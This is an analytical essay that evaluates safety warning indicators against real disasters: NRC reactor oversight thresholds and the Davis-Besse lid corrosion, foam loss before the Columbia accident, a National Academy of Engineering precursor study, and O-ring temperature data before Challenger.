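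If the indicators had shown a serious decline at Davis-Besse in the 1990s, the staff would have had to mark them wrong, because the plant's rating was average. If the managers missed a problem and the indicators didn't show it either, the test would have counted that as agreement. A test of this kind can show that indicators would be a cheaper or more consistent substitute for the managers' judgement, but not that they would reveal problems the managers had missed.

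The NRC tested some of the other indicators in the same way and published enough detail to score one of them, which counts releases of radioactive liquid or gas above set levels. Readings were in the white band at 4 of the 11 sites with a poor reputation for controlling releases and at none of the 6 sites with a good one. Treating a poor reputation as the equivalent of an accident, the hit rate is 36% and the false alarm rate is zero. Because the samples are so small, the true hit rate could be from about 11% to 69%, and the true false alarm rate as high as 46%.

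The staff also used the results to drop a proposed indicator, a count of how often safety systems had activated. The count put only one plant in the white band, and another indicator had already flagged that plant. Lowering the threshold by one would have caught three watch-list plants and two average ones, but other indicators had identified all five. Dropping it made sense if the aim was to reproduce the ratings with as few indicators as possible.

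### Scrams with complications

In July 2007 the NRC introduced an indicator for scrams with complications. A scram, or rapid reactor shutdown, counts as complicated if it involves certain difficulties, such as the loss of main feedwater or of power to emergency equipment. While developing the indicator, staff compared it with precursors from 2003 to mid-2004 and with events from 2005 to mid-2006 that had prompted special inspections. The indicator flagged every one of these events that involved a scram and had enough information to judge.

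This test used real precursors instead of reputations, a clear improvement on the 1999 test. The hit rate was 100%, but the lead time was zero, because the complicated scram and the precursor are the same event. The agreement was also partly built in, because precursor scores depend on whether a plant still had the means to cool its core, and several of the complications on the checklist concern the same thing. The test does show that a simple checklist picks out the same scrams as a full risk calculation.

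"Fired" probably means only that the indicator counted the scram. A plant turns white after more than one complicated scram in four quarters, so a single precursor would normally leave it green. The staff also applied the indicator to scrams from 1995 to 2000 and found that about 5% of plants would have been white, roughly the share they had aimed for when setting the thresholds for other indicators.

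### Why nearly every plant is green

To set the line between green and white, NRC staff took the highest value each plant had recorded for an indicator and chose a round number that about 95% of the plants had stayed below. They preferred this to the mean plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants could raise that figure and make the threshold too lenient. As a check, they put the thresholds into risk models of sample plants and confirmed that the frequency of core damage would rise by less than 10⁻⁵ per year.

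The staff used the risk models to set the higher thresholds where possible. Yellow starts at the reading that corresponds to an increase in core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, and red at 10⁻⁴. The indicator for unplanned scrams turns white above 3 per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year), yellow above 6 and red above 25. For some indicators, even large changes hardly affected the modelled risk, so the staff had to use legal limits or their own judgement.

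A threshold set at the 95% mark identifies unusual plants. The method limits the number of alarms in advance, but it does not use the readings from before past accidents or precursors, so it does not control what share of such events the alarms would catch.

Some of the other thresholds have a weaker basis. One indicator is the share of emergency drill tasks, such as notifying the authorities, that staff perform correctly and on time. NRC staff estimated from inspection reports that plants had failed 51 of 1,410 tasks, a success rate of 96%. They then took the square root of that percentage, got 9.7, called it the standard deviation and subtracted it to reach 87%, which they rounded up to a threshold of 90%. The manual says this may not be rigorous. A typical plant has about 120 such tasks in two years, for which chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points.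 A plant could therefore perform much worse than chance would explain and still be rated green.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, reviewed the new system in March 2000. According to the committee's *Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2000), its members could not agree on the thresholds. Some thought they were too high to give early warning. These members expected nearly every indicator to be green all the time, and thought companies would have less reason to improve if people took green to mean good. Others found the thresholds acceptable for picking out unusual plants.

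Another group on the committee thought industry-wide thresholds were fundamentally flawed. They argued that each plant has its own pattern of risks, so its thresholds should be based on its own history. A plant that had always performed well could get much worse before it crossed a threshold based on the whole industry. The committee as a whole still recommended starting the new system, and asked for more indicators, including ones for safety culture and for how well companies find and fix their own problems.

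A year earlier, members of the public and the industry had raised a related worry about plants with many small problems, possibly precursors of something serious, but few or none that crossed a threshold. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-Up to SECY-99-007)*, replied that staff would review groups of problems that existed at the same time. NRC researchers were also studying whether they could calculate the combined risk of many small problems. In the meantime, staff would keep recording and tracking problems too minor to turn a plant white.

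### The hole in the reactor lid

The water that cools a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When this water leaks, it usually flashes to steam and leaves harmless dry crystals. But if it stays liquid, the acid can eat through carbon steel at up to 4 inches a year, according to a 1987 industry study.

At Davis-Besse, water leaked from a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. Acid in the water dissolved a cavity the size of a pineapple through the lid's 6-inch steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant through the hole, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted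 another 2 to 13 months.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had missed this. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes several signs from the preceding years:

| Sign | Before mid-1998 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified coolant leakage | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | up to 0.8 from mid-1998, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
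| Cleaning of the containment air coolers | seldom needed | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Filters on radiation monitors | replaced about once a month | clogged with boric acid hundreds of times by 2002 |

The filters also collected particles of rust, a sign that steel was corroding somewhere. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, a company official reportedly showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the lid, but the inspector did not remember seeing them.

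None of this affected Davis-Besse's ratings, which were all green from April 2000, when the NRC introduced colour ratings, until workers found the cavity. The NRC had also regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer before April 2000.

### Did the readings change?

Unidentified leakage did rise, and even after the 1999 repair it was at least two and a half times its earlier level. But FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity was leaking only about 0.025 gallons a minute. Total leakage rose by roughly four to eight times that amount, so most of the increase may have come from somewhere else. The measurement is also rough. Operators compare how much water the system should contain with how much it does, then subtract known leaks, and the result can swing between positive and negative from one day to the next.

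The 0.8 peak is even less useful as a sign of corrosion. Most of the water leaking at that time came from a faulty relief valve, which masked the leak in the lid. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve, NRC inspectors concluded that the company's efforts to reduce leakage had been effective.

The coolers and filters were probably better evidence, since they showed where the boric acid was going. But a count of cleanings would have been a misleading indicator. Staff did not clean the coolers between May 2001 and the shutdown in February 2002, so the count would have dropped to zero. When they next cleaned them, they removed 15 five-gallon buckets of boric acid.

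### Did anything cross a threshold?

The Reactor Oversight Process has an indicator for coolant leakage. According to the manual, it counts *identified* leakage, meaning leaks whose source the operators know. A plant reports the month's highest figure as a percentage of the legal limit, and the indicator turns white above 50% and yellow above 100%. Nobody at Davis-Besse knew that the nozzle was leaking, so the indicator did not include the leak.

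Unidentified leakage has a separate legal limit of 1 gallon a minute, which Davis-Besse never reached. If the official indicator had covered this leakage with the same 50% threshold, the 1998 peak, caused by the relief valve, would have changed the plant's rating to white. After the repair, the reading would have settled at 15% to 25% of the limit, and the plant would have been rated green again for more than two years while acid corroded the lid.

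NRC staff had reason to know that such thresholds were too high to be of much use. They had dropped a proposed indicator for leakage from the containment building, partly because plants usually operate so far below the legal limits that they would almost never reach 50% of those limits. They kept the coolant leakage indicator, although the same reasoning applied to it.

A threshold based on the plant's own history, which some advisory committee members wanted, would have done better if it had covered unidentified leakage. A reading of 0.15 would have stood out at a plant used to 0.06 or less. But if each reactor's threshold is set at the 95th percentile of its own normal readings, each reactor will exceed it about 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. With 104 licensed reactors, that is about five false alarms a quarter from this one indicator.

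No official indicator covered the coolers and filters, so they had no threshold. To set a threshold, an analyst would need the cleaning records of other reactors, including reactors with dirty coolers but an undamaged lid.

### Would anyone have acted?

Leakage was above its old level from mid-1998, more than three years before the shutdown. That was enough time to clean and inspect the lid thoroughly, which would have taken one refuelling shutdown.

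Whether the signs gave reason to act is harder to judge, especially for anyone who knows about the cavity. The inspectors saw most of the signs but did not recognise what they meant. One told GAO that he would not have thought the photographs significant even if he had seen them. A regional inspector who oversaw the work in 2000 was unaware of the NRC's own notices about boric acid. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers part of routine maintenance, and NRC inspection reports in 1999 described the clogged filters as a distraction for plant staff.

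The new system probably made things worse. From the spring of 2000, inspection reports could discuss only problems of more than minor significance. Leakage below the legal limit did not qualify, so it no longer appeared in the reports. People had asked in 1999 about this situation, in which a plant has several small problems but crosses no threshold. GAO found that none of the NRC's assessments of the plant between April 2000 and the discovery mentioned leakage or any other sign of corrosion.

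A discovery at another plant led workers to the cavity. In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large cracks around several nozzles. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their own nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. Workers found the cavity while dealing with the cracked nozzles there. A precursor program is supposed to help in this way, by using a finding at one plant to prompt inspections at others. In this case it helped without any indicator at Davis-Besse crossing a threshold.

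In the four-cell table, Davis-Besse is a miss for the official indicators. According to the NRC's manual, a few serious events may come with little or no warning from the indicators, and inspections are meant to fill the gaps. But the inspectors missed this one too. The case shows that a plant with only green ratings is not necessarily in good condition. The advisory committee had warned in 2000 that people might assume it was.

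### How serious it was

The NRC finished scoring the event on January 31, 2005, almost three years after the discovery. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) puts the increase in core damage probability at 6 in 1,000 (6×10⁻³), six times the cut-off for a significant precursor.

The score covers two other faults besides the damage to the lid. During the long shutdown, FirstEnergy found that loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the screen on the emergency sump, which collects spilled coolant so that pumps can send it back to the reactor. It also found that debris in this water would have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. All three faults had existed at the same time for at least a year, so NRC analysts scored them together over that year.

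The largest contribution comes from a sequence in which the lid gives way, causing a large leak, and the sump then clogs. The analysts estimated a 3% chance of a large leak during the year, a 20% chance that the sump would then clog, and an 80% chance that the operators would fail to recover. The product, 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.8×10⁻³, is about four-fifths of the total.

The damaged lid alone scored above 10⁻⁴. The sump and the pumps each scored in the 10⁻⁶ range on the analysts' best estimates, barely high enough to count as precursors. The combination was much worse because the damaged lid made a large leak far more likely, and the clogged sump would have made such a leak far harder for the reactor to survive.

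These figures are uncertain because the estimated chance of a leak depends on experts' guesses about how large the cavity had been a year earlier. Different assumptions about the sump also move the total from the middle of the 10⁻³ range to the top of the 10⁻² range, though even the low end would make the event a significant precursor.

The pump fault and some of the sump's problems dated from the plant's construction. An unavailability indicator like Brookhaven's could not have warned of them, because it counts hours of known or estimated downtime, and a design flaw adds none if tests don't reveal it. The 1999 comparison had already shown this limit at plants whose poor ratings came from design problems. If Plant 2 was Davis-Besse, the indicator worked there in 1985, when pumps kept breaking down, but would not have helped in 2002.

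### The argument over early warning

GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect early signs of deteriorating safety at a plant. It had found many such signs at Davis-Besse. For over a decade, mainly because of the cost, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. Its staff had left boric acid on the lid because the schedule for restarting the plant allowed no time to remove it all. GAO pointed out that neither the NRC's inspections nor its indicators assessed safety culture directly. Four years earlier, the advisory committee had asked for an indicator of safety culture.

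The NRC rejected the recommendation, arguing that gathering this kind of information would require it to get involved in running the plants, which is the companies' job. GAO replied that it wanted the agency to analyse data for changes in a company's performance or approach to safety, not to tell companies how to manage.

This disagreement was about the regulator's role and did not settle whether such an indicator would work. GAO's best evidence came from a plant where the outcome was already known. Putting off expensive modifications and restarting on a tight schedule may also be common at plants where nothing goes wrong, and estimating the false alarm rate would require a comparison with those plants.

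The NRC tightened its rules on inspecting reactor lids, and GAO thought another case of severe lid corrosion was unlikely any time soon. But the leakage indicator did not change. In the manual that took effect on January 1, 2025, it still counts only identified leakage, with thresholds at 50% and 100% of the limit, and the entry for significant changes reads "None".

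## The National Academy of Engineering study and the loss of Columbia

On February 1, 2003, less than a year after workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while re-entering the atmosphere, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. That month the National Academy of Engineering, which advises the US government, began the Accident Precursors Project. The project's report, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, 2004), notes that after a disaster people ask why nobody recognised the warning signs, which assumes that people can and should recognise them in advance. The project set out to examine that assumption, and in July 2003 its committee held a workshop with experts from aerospace, aviation, chemicals, health care and nuclear power.

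### What counts as a precursor

The committee defined precursors broadly, as "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". A National Academy of Engineering note to workshop participants proposed a narrower definition, "events in the accident chain". Read strictly, the broad definition includes a badly glued heat-shield tile, because that is a condition, while under the narrower one there is no precursor until the tile comes off.

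An organisation also has to decide how serious an event must be before people report it. If the threshold is high, some dangerous events go unreported (false negatives), especially ones that nobody anticipated. If the threshold is low, analysts have to deal with many reports of events that pose no significant risk (false positives), and people may decide that the system has little value. (The committee's text and its table apply the labels "Type I" and "Type II" to opposite errors, so the plain names are safer.) The committee advised that even a strict system should let people report something severe and unexpected.

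Bagian (2004), in *The Opportunity of Precursors*, gives examples from the hospitals of the Department of Veterans Affairs, where he ran the patient safety centre. His staff could easily have issued 100 safety alerts a day, but they sent three or four a month so that hospitals would not start ignoring them. They did act on a single report of a patient pinned to an MRI scanner by "sandbags" full of magnetic particles. When they visited other hospitals, they found similar problems were common, although nobody had reported any.

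Bagian concludes that the number of voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, makes the same point about pilots' reports. Reporting rose thirtyfold when Bagian's department spelled out which acts could lead to punishment. An indicator based on the number of reports would have shown a sharp drop in safety, but staff had probably become more willing to report.

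### Evidence of danger and of resilience

The National Academy of Engineering committee's check on whether failures are independent can also show how far off a risk model is. Suppose a model includes two pumps, each out of order 2% of the time, and assumes that they fail independently. Both should be out of order 0.04% of the time, or about 4 days in 10,000. If the records show that both were out on 12 of those days, the pumps probably share a cause of failure, and any accident that requires both to fail is about three times as likely as the model predicts.

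It is harder to say what a precursor implies about the chance of an accident. The committee calls precursors that did not lead to accidents inherently ambiguous, because each shows both that something went wrong and that the system survived it.

In a hypothetical example, engineers expect a part to come off a rocket on 1 flight in 100. They think the rocket is equally likely to be fragile, in which case losing the part destroys it half the time, or tough, in which case losing the part destroys it 1% of the time. The part then comes off harmlessly, and they realise that it will come off on about 1 flight in 10. Each further harmless loss makes it less likely that the rocket is fragile.

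| Harmless losses so far | Chance of losing the part | Chance that a loss is fatal | Risk per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25.5% | 0.26% |
| 1 | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 10% | 6.6% | 0.66% |
| 6 | 10% | 1.8% | 0.18% |

The engineers are right to be alarmed when the rocket first loses a piece. After six such losses, they consider the rocket safer than they did at the start. Their arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the weak assumption that every loss tests the rocket equally. If a small piece comes off and misses, the engineers learn very little about what a large piece would do if it hit.

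### Foam loss as an indicator

Foam insulation kept ice from forming on the shuttle's external tank, which held extremely cold fuel. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), photographs show foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions for which they were available, or 82%. The National Academy of Engineering's committee gives this as the number of missions on which foam hit the orbiter, but the Board counted missions on which the tank lost foam.

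Foam loss is almost useless as a yes-or-no indicator. Excluding Columbia's last flight, its false alarm rate is 64 out of 78, also 82%. Its precision is 1 in 65, hardly better than the base rate of 1 in 79. The Board inferred from tile damage that foam had come off on the other missions too, in which case the indicator was positive on every mission.

A narrower indicator, foam loss from the left bipod ramp, does better. This ramp was a thick wedge of foam where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter, and it was the source of the foam that hit Columbia. The Board found that the ramp had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with images good enough to tell, including Columbia's last. That gives a false alarm rate of about 8% and a precision of 1 in 7.

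This score is too favorable, because an analyst would have singled out the left ramp only after knowing that it caused the accident. It also relies on data that NASA did not have at the time, since nobody had noticed two of the six earlier losses until the Board told NASA to review its old images.

Uneven records can also create a false pattern. Five of the seven losses happened on Columbia flights, which could suggest a fault with that orbiter. The Board attributed the pattern to differences in camera coverage, since it had usable images from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but only 14 of Discovery's 30. Camera coverage is probably only part of the explanation. If the seven losses had been spread at random over all flights, Columbia would have had at least five of them about 1% of the time. If they had been spread only over flights with images, the chance would still be only about 5%.

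### Would a measure of severity have done better?

A graded indicator could have separated routine damage from dangerous damage, but the result depends on what it measured. After each landing, workers counted the dents and gouges in the orbiter's tiles. The average was 143, of which 31 were larger than an inch. Different measures of severity draw attention to different flights:

| Measure | Flight that stands out | Source of the debris |
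|---|---|---|
| Number of marks over an inch | STS-27R, December 1988 (298) | nose cap of a booster rocket |
| Largest single area of tile damage | STS-50, June 1992 (9 by 4.5 inches) | left bipod ramp |
| Damage to the wing's leading edge | STS-45, March 1992 (two gouges) | unexplained |

STS-27R, a flight by the orbiter Atlantis, came closest to disaster. Debris knocked off a whole tile, and the commander later told the Board that the heat might have burned through the orbiter if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be underneath. A severity indicator would certainly have crossed its threshold, 14 years before Columbia was lost. But the debris was nose cap material, not foam, and NASA considered the matter closed after switching to an improved material for the cap.

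The number of large marks would not have drawn attention to the bipod ramp. Two flights on which the ramp lost foam, STS-32R and STS-52, had fewer large marks than average. On STS-112, in October 2002, the foam hit a booster instead of the orbiter, so a count of damaged tiles would have missed it. The best clue to the part that failed came from STS-45, on which something had gouged one of the carbon panels along the front edge of the right wing, but a single gouged panel would have been weak evidence for a threshold.

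All these measures also depend on inspections after landing, so they would have come too late for Columbia's last flight. The size and speed of the debris were available sooner. The Board estimates that the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, and it was travelling at roughly 700 feet per second. Its energy was around 13,000 foot-pounds, some two million times the 0.006 foot-pounds that the design rules required the heat shield to withstand. But every shuttle mission had broken the rules on debris impacts, so exceeding that limit no longer alarmed anyone.

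While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which predicted that the foam had gone all the way through a tile. They discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. The foam was 400 times the size of the largest pieces used in those tests, which were 3 cubic inches.

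A similar model, based on tests with ice, predicted that debris would break through a carbon panel if it hit at more than 15 degrees. In one of the engineers' 15 scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that the panel would survive, because foam is less dense than ice.

Two graded measures crossed a threshold during the flight, but the engineers had plausible reasons to disregard both. They wanted photographs of the wing to settle the question. NASA staff requested photographs three times, but managers declined to obtain any. The crew stayed in orbit for 16 days, and the Board describes a rescue or repair that might have brought them home, so there may have been enough lead time to act on this kind of warning.

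### The tile study and the choice of precursor

NASA had already paid for an analysis of the risk from damaged tiles. Paté-Cornell (2004) describes in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* how she and Paul Fischbeck did it, using records from the first 33 flights. They overlaid the maps of debris hits and found a cluster under the right wing, so a model that assumed the hits were spread evenly would have been wrong. They traced the cluster to foam coming loose around a fuel line.

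They then estimated the chance that a tile would come off, that its neighbours would follow, that heat would burn through the orbiter's skin, and that the damage would disable something vital. In 1990 they put the risk of losing an orbiter this way at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with debris accounting for around 40% of that risk.

Paté-Cornell writes that the Columbia accident unfortunately proved the value of acting on the study. The accident supports her warning about foam, but the foam broke a carbon panel, and she acknowledges that she had generally not examined those panels. The accident is also a poor test of the 1-in-1,000 figure, because even if that figure was right, there was still about an 11% chance of at least one such loss in 113 flights.

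NASA thought the estimate was too high, since several flights had gone by without losing a tile. A contractor redid the analysis with a different precursor, the number of tiles lost in flight instead of the number weakly bonded. The shuttle had lost only one tile in its first 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate went back up to about 1 in 1,000.

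An estimate based on so few events was bound to vary widely. One loss in 68 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 13. Paté-Cornell argues that weak bonds were the better precursor because technicians could find them before any tiles came off. Weak bonds are conditions, so a strict reading of the workshop's narrower definition would have excluded them.

### Normalization of deviance

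The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, calls it "normalization of deviance" when people come to accept events that their own rules say should not happen. NASA's handling of foam loss followed this pattern. At first, staff recorded each serious loss as an in-flight anomaly, which they had to fix or show to be safe before the next launch. In 1992 they launched a mission with a foam anomaly still open. In 1993 they closed others on the grounds that the damage was "in-family", meaning within previous experience. After the bipod ramp lost foam in October 2002, managers did not declare an anomaly. They asked for a study of the cause, and the deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight.

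"In-family" works as a threshold that can only rise, because each record-setting event that does no serious harm becomes part of the experience used to judge the next one. A backtest has to use the threshold that applied at the time, because the rules of 1981 would count events that nobody at NASA still regarded as alarms.

At a review on October 31, 2002, managers defended the next launch partly by arguing that foam had never dangerously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the bipod ramp. Those three flights were weak evidence that such losses were safe, because even if each loss had a 60% chance of destroying the shuttle, three in a row would end harmlessly about 6% of the time.

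NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramps would not lose foam on the next flight. It used one loss in 61 flights and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to lose foam, although no one had seen the right one lose any. It left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about and did not account for flights without images. The four known losses, over 71 flights with usable images, give a chance of about 6% per flight. The Board's fuller count gives about 10%.

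Vaughan, in *System Effects*, argues that these decisions made sense to the people who made them. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some events were so unusual that engineers did not expect them to happen again, and others were so frequent that they seemed normal. Every mission also produced anomalies in many other parts, so a rule strict enough to stop flights for foam loss might also have stopped them for many other anomalies. An analyst who looks only at foam loss therefore underestimates how many false alarms NASA would have faced.

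### What the study left untested

The committee never tested its starting assumption that people can recognise the signals before an accident, and it did not backtest any indicator. Its examples of near misses, such as those before the Concorde crash in 2000, all preceded actual disasters, so they cannot be used to estimate a false alarm rate. Its evidence that precursor programs work consists largely of hazards people found and fixes they made.

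The strongest outcome evidence the National Academy of Engineering study cites is for hospital software that warns doctors about prescribing errors. Several studies found that such software sharply reduced harm from drugs. This shows the value of catching an error on the spot, but not that a rising number of errors predicts a later accident.

The committee knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit analysis of precursor programs, but it firmly believed that such programs could be, and often were, worth the money. It said too little scientific evaluation had been done to know which methods worked best, and it asked for research on how much these programs reduce risk.

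Later evaluations of a railroad program address part of this. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, studied a program that lets US railroad workers report close calls without fear of punishment. They used interviews, surveys, federal accident data and records of what railroads had done in response. Of these responses, 43.5% were administrative or organisational and 15.5% were engineering changes, but these figures don't measure how well the responses worked. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) aimed only to document how one large railroad set up the program and to give that railroad feedback.

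Even a clear fall in accidents at participating railroads would not show whether the number of close calls predicts accidents. Railroads choose whether to join, and those that do may already be improving. The scheme could also prevent accidents by exposing hazards, even if the number of close calls had no predictive value. Testing whether the number is predictive would require comparing close calls in one period with accidents in the next, as Yorio and Moore did for mines, and allowing for changes in workers' willingness to report.

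## O-ring damage and temperature before the loss of Challenger

A comparison like that needs records of the times when nothing went wrong, and such records exist for the space shuttle's booster rockets. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two boosters.

Workers assembled each booster from segments at the launch site, connecting them at three field joints. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to spring back into a gap, so the candidate indicator is the temperature of the joints at launch. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, and no earlier shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F.

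### The night before the launch

On the evening of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F. NASA asked the company to reconsider, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986), the officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' advice or the recent trouble with O-rings.

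Accounts differ on what evidence people discussed that night. The Rogers Commission found that managers had compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989; introduction reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*) gives a similar account. But *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) says nobody drew up that comparison until after the accident, when two Thiokol employees used it to illustrate the reasoning.

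The surviving chart supports Simonoff. The Online Ethics Center's reproduction lists O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F, and for four ground test firings. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, report that the engineers had no other flight temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985 but never received them. Hot gas had got past primary O-rings on both flights, so the chart suggested that the seals could leak in warm weather as well as cold.

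### The damaged flights alone

The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and the boosters from one of those flights were lost at sea. The Rogers Commission counted an O-ring as having "thermal distress" if it showed erosion, excessive heating or blow-by (hot gas getting past the ring). Seven of the 23 flights with recovered boosters had such damage in the field joints.

| Joint temperature (°F) | Flights | Flights with damage | Primary O-rings damaged |
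|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 57 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 66–69 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 72–73 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 76–81 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Among the seven flights with O-ring damage, temperature seems unrelated to the number of damaged O-rings. Four of the flights were colder than 65°F and three were warmer, and the coldest and the warmest each had two damaged O-rings. The correlation between temperature and the number damaged is 0.02.

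Even that result depends on a single O-ring. Cherry discusses the case in which the warmest of the seven flights came back with one damaged O-ring instead of two. The correlation would then have been −0.58, and the flights would have looked like evidence against launching in the cold.

### Adding the sixteen undamaged flights

All sixteen undamaged flights had joints at 66°F or above. Counting anything below 65°F as an alarm gives this table:

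| | Damage | No damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 65°F (alarm)** | 4 | 0 |
| **Above 65°F (no alarm)** | 3 | 16 |

The hit rate is 4 out of 7 (57%), the false alarm rate is 0 out of 16, and the precision is 4 out of 4. With so few flights, the 95% intervals are wide, at 18% to 90% for the hit rate, 0% to 21% for the false alarm rate, and 40% to 100% for the precision. Still, if temperature were unrelated to damage, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be only about 1 in 250.

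The damaged flights alone give the hit rate but not the other two figures. All four cold launches had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warm ones. Selecting only the flights with damage hid that difference, because it left four cold flights and three warm ones, which looks close to an even split.

The 65°F line falls in a convenient gap in the data that an analyst can see only afterwards. A line at 71°F would have flagged six of the seven damaged flights, but also eight of the sixteen undamaged ones.

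The result also depends on what counts as damage. The boosters had O-rings in their nozzle joints too, and those came back damaged more often. Robison and colleagues argue that the engineers feared blow-by in particular, because it meant that the primary O-ring had not sealed in time. With the line kept at 65°F, the scores are:

| What counts as damage | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
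| Any damage in a field joint | 4 of 7 | 0 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Any damage in a field or nozzle joint | 4 of 14 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| Blow-by in a field joint | 1 of 2 | 3 of 21 | 1 of 4 |

If nozzle damage counts, the four coldest flights would all have been damaged by chance about 11% of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence of a link with temperature. There was still a good reason to concentrate on field joints. In August 1985, before the accident, Thiokol told NASA that these joints posed the greatest potential risk because their backup seals might not hold.

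The blow-by figures do not measure severity. According to Robison and colleagues, the 53°F flight had jet-black soot along an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of another. The 75°F flight had light grey soot along an arc of 30 to 40 degrees. The engineers inferred from only these two flights that cold made the leak worse.

### The regression

A two-by-two table treats 53°F and 63°F alike and gives no estimate for 31°F. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley therefore used logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the chance of damage. If p is the chance that any one of the six primary O-rings in the field joints is damaged at temperature t, the model is

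ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of damage, which can take any value even though p must stay between 0 and 1. The model treats the six O-rings as independent at a given temperature, and fitting it means choosing the a and b that make the observed damage most probable. Simonoff gives a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156 for these flights, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12%.

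| | 60°F | 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of damage to a given O-ring | 14% | 82% |
| 95% interval | 7% to 26% | 16% to 99% |
| Expected number damaged, out of six | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Damage alone did not destroy a shuttle. For that, hot gas had to get past the primary O-ring and the backup had to fail as well. A National Research Council appendix of 1988, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, multiplies out the steps for one joint at 31°F:

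1. The primary O-ring erodes: 95%. This is higher than 82% because the committee fitted its curve to erosion only, and the 75°F flight had blow-by without erosion.
2. Gas gets past the eroded O-ring: 29%, from 7 cases in 24.
3. The gas erodes the backup O-ring: 29%, from 2 cases in 7.
4. The eroded backup fails: unknown, because none had ever failed. Call it s.

The product is about 0.079 × s per joint, so the chance that at least one of the six joints fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079 × s)⁶, which is 11% if s is 25% and 39% if s is 100%. The flight record contains no information about s, so engineers would have had to estimate it from tests or judgement. Even with s fixed at 25%, the committee's 90% interval runs from 1% to 12%. The committee offered the calculation only to illustrate the method.

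Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least about 2% at 60°F. The comparison matters more than either figure because NASA could have waited for a warmer day.

### Predicting far below the coldest flight

Joint temperatures on the earlier flights spanned 28 degrees, and Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than the coldest of them. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls this an "enormous extrapolation". The statisticians Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal also exchanged views on it in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991).

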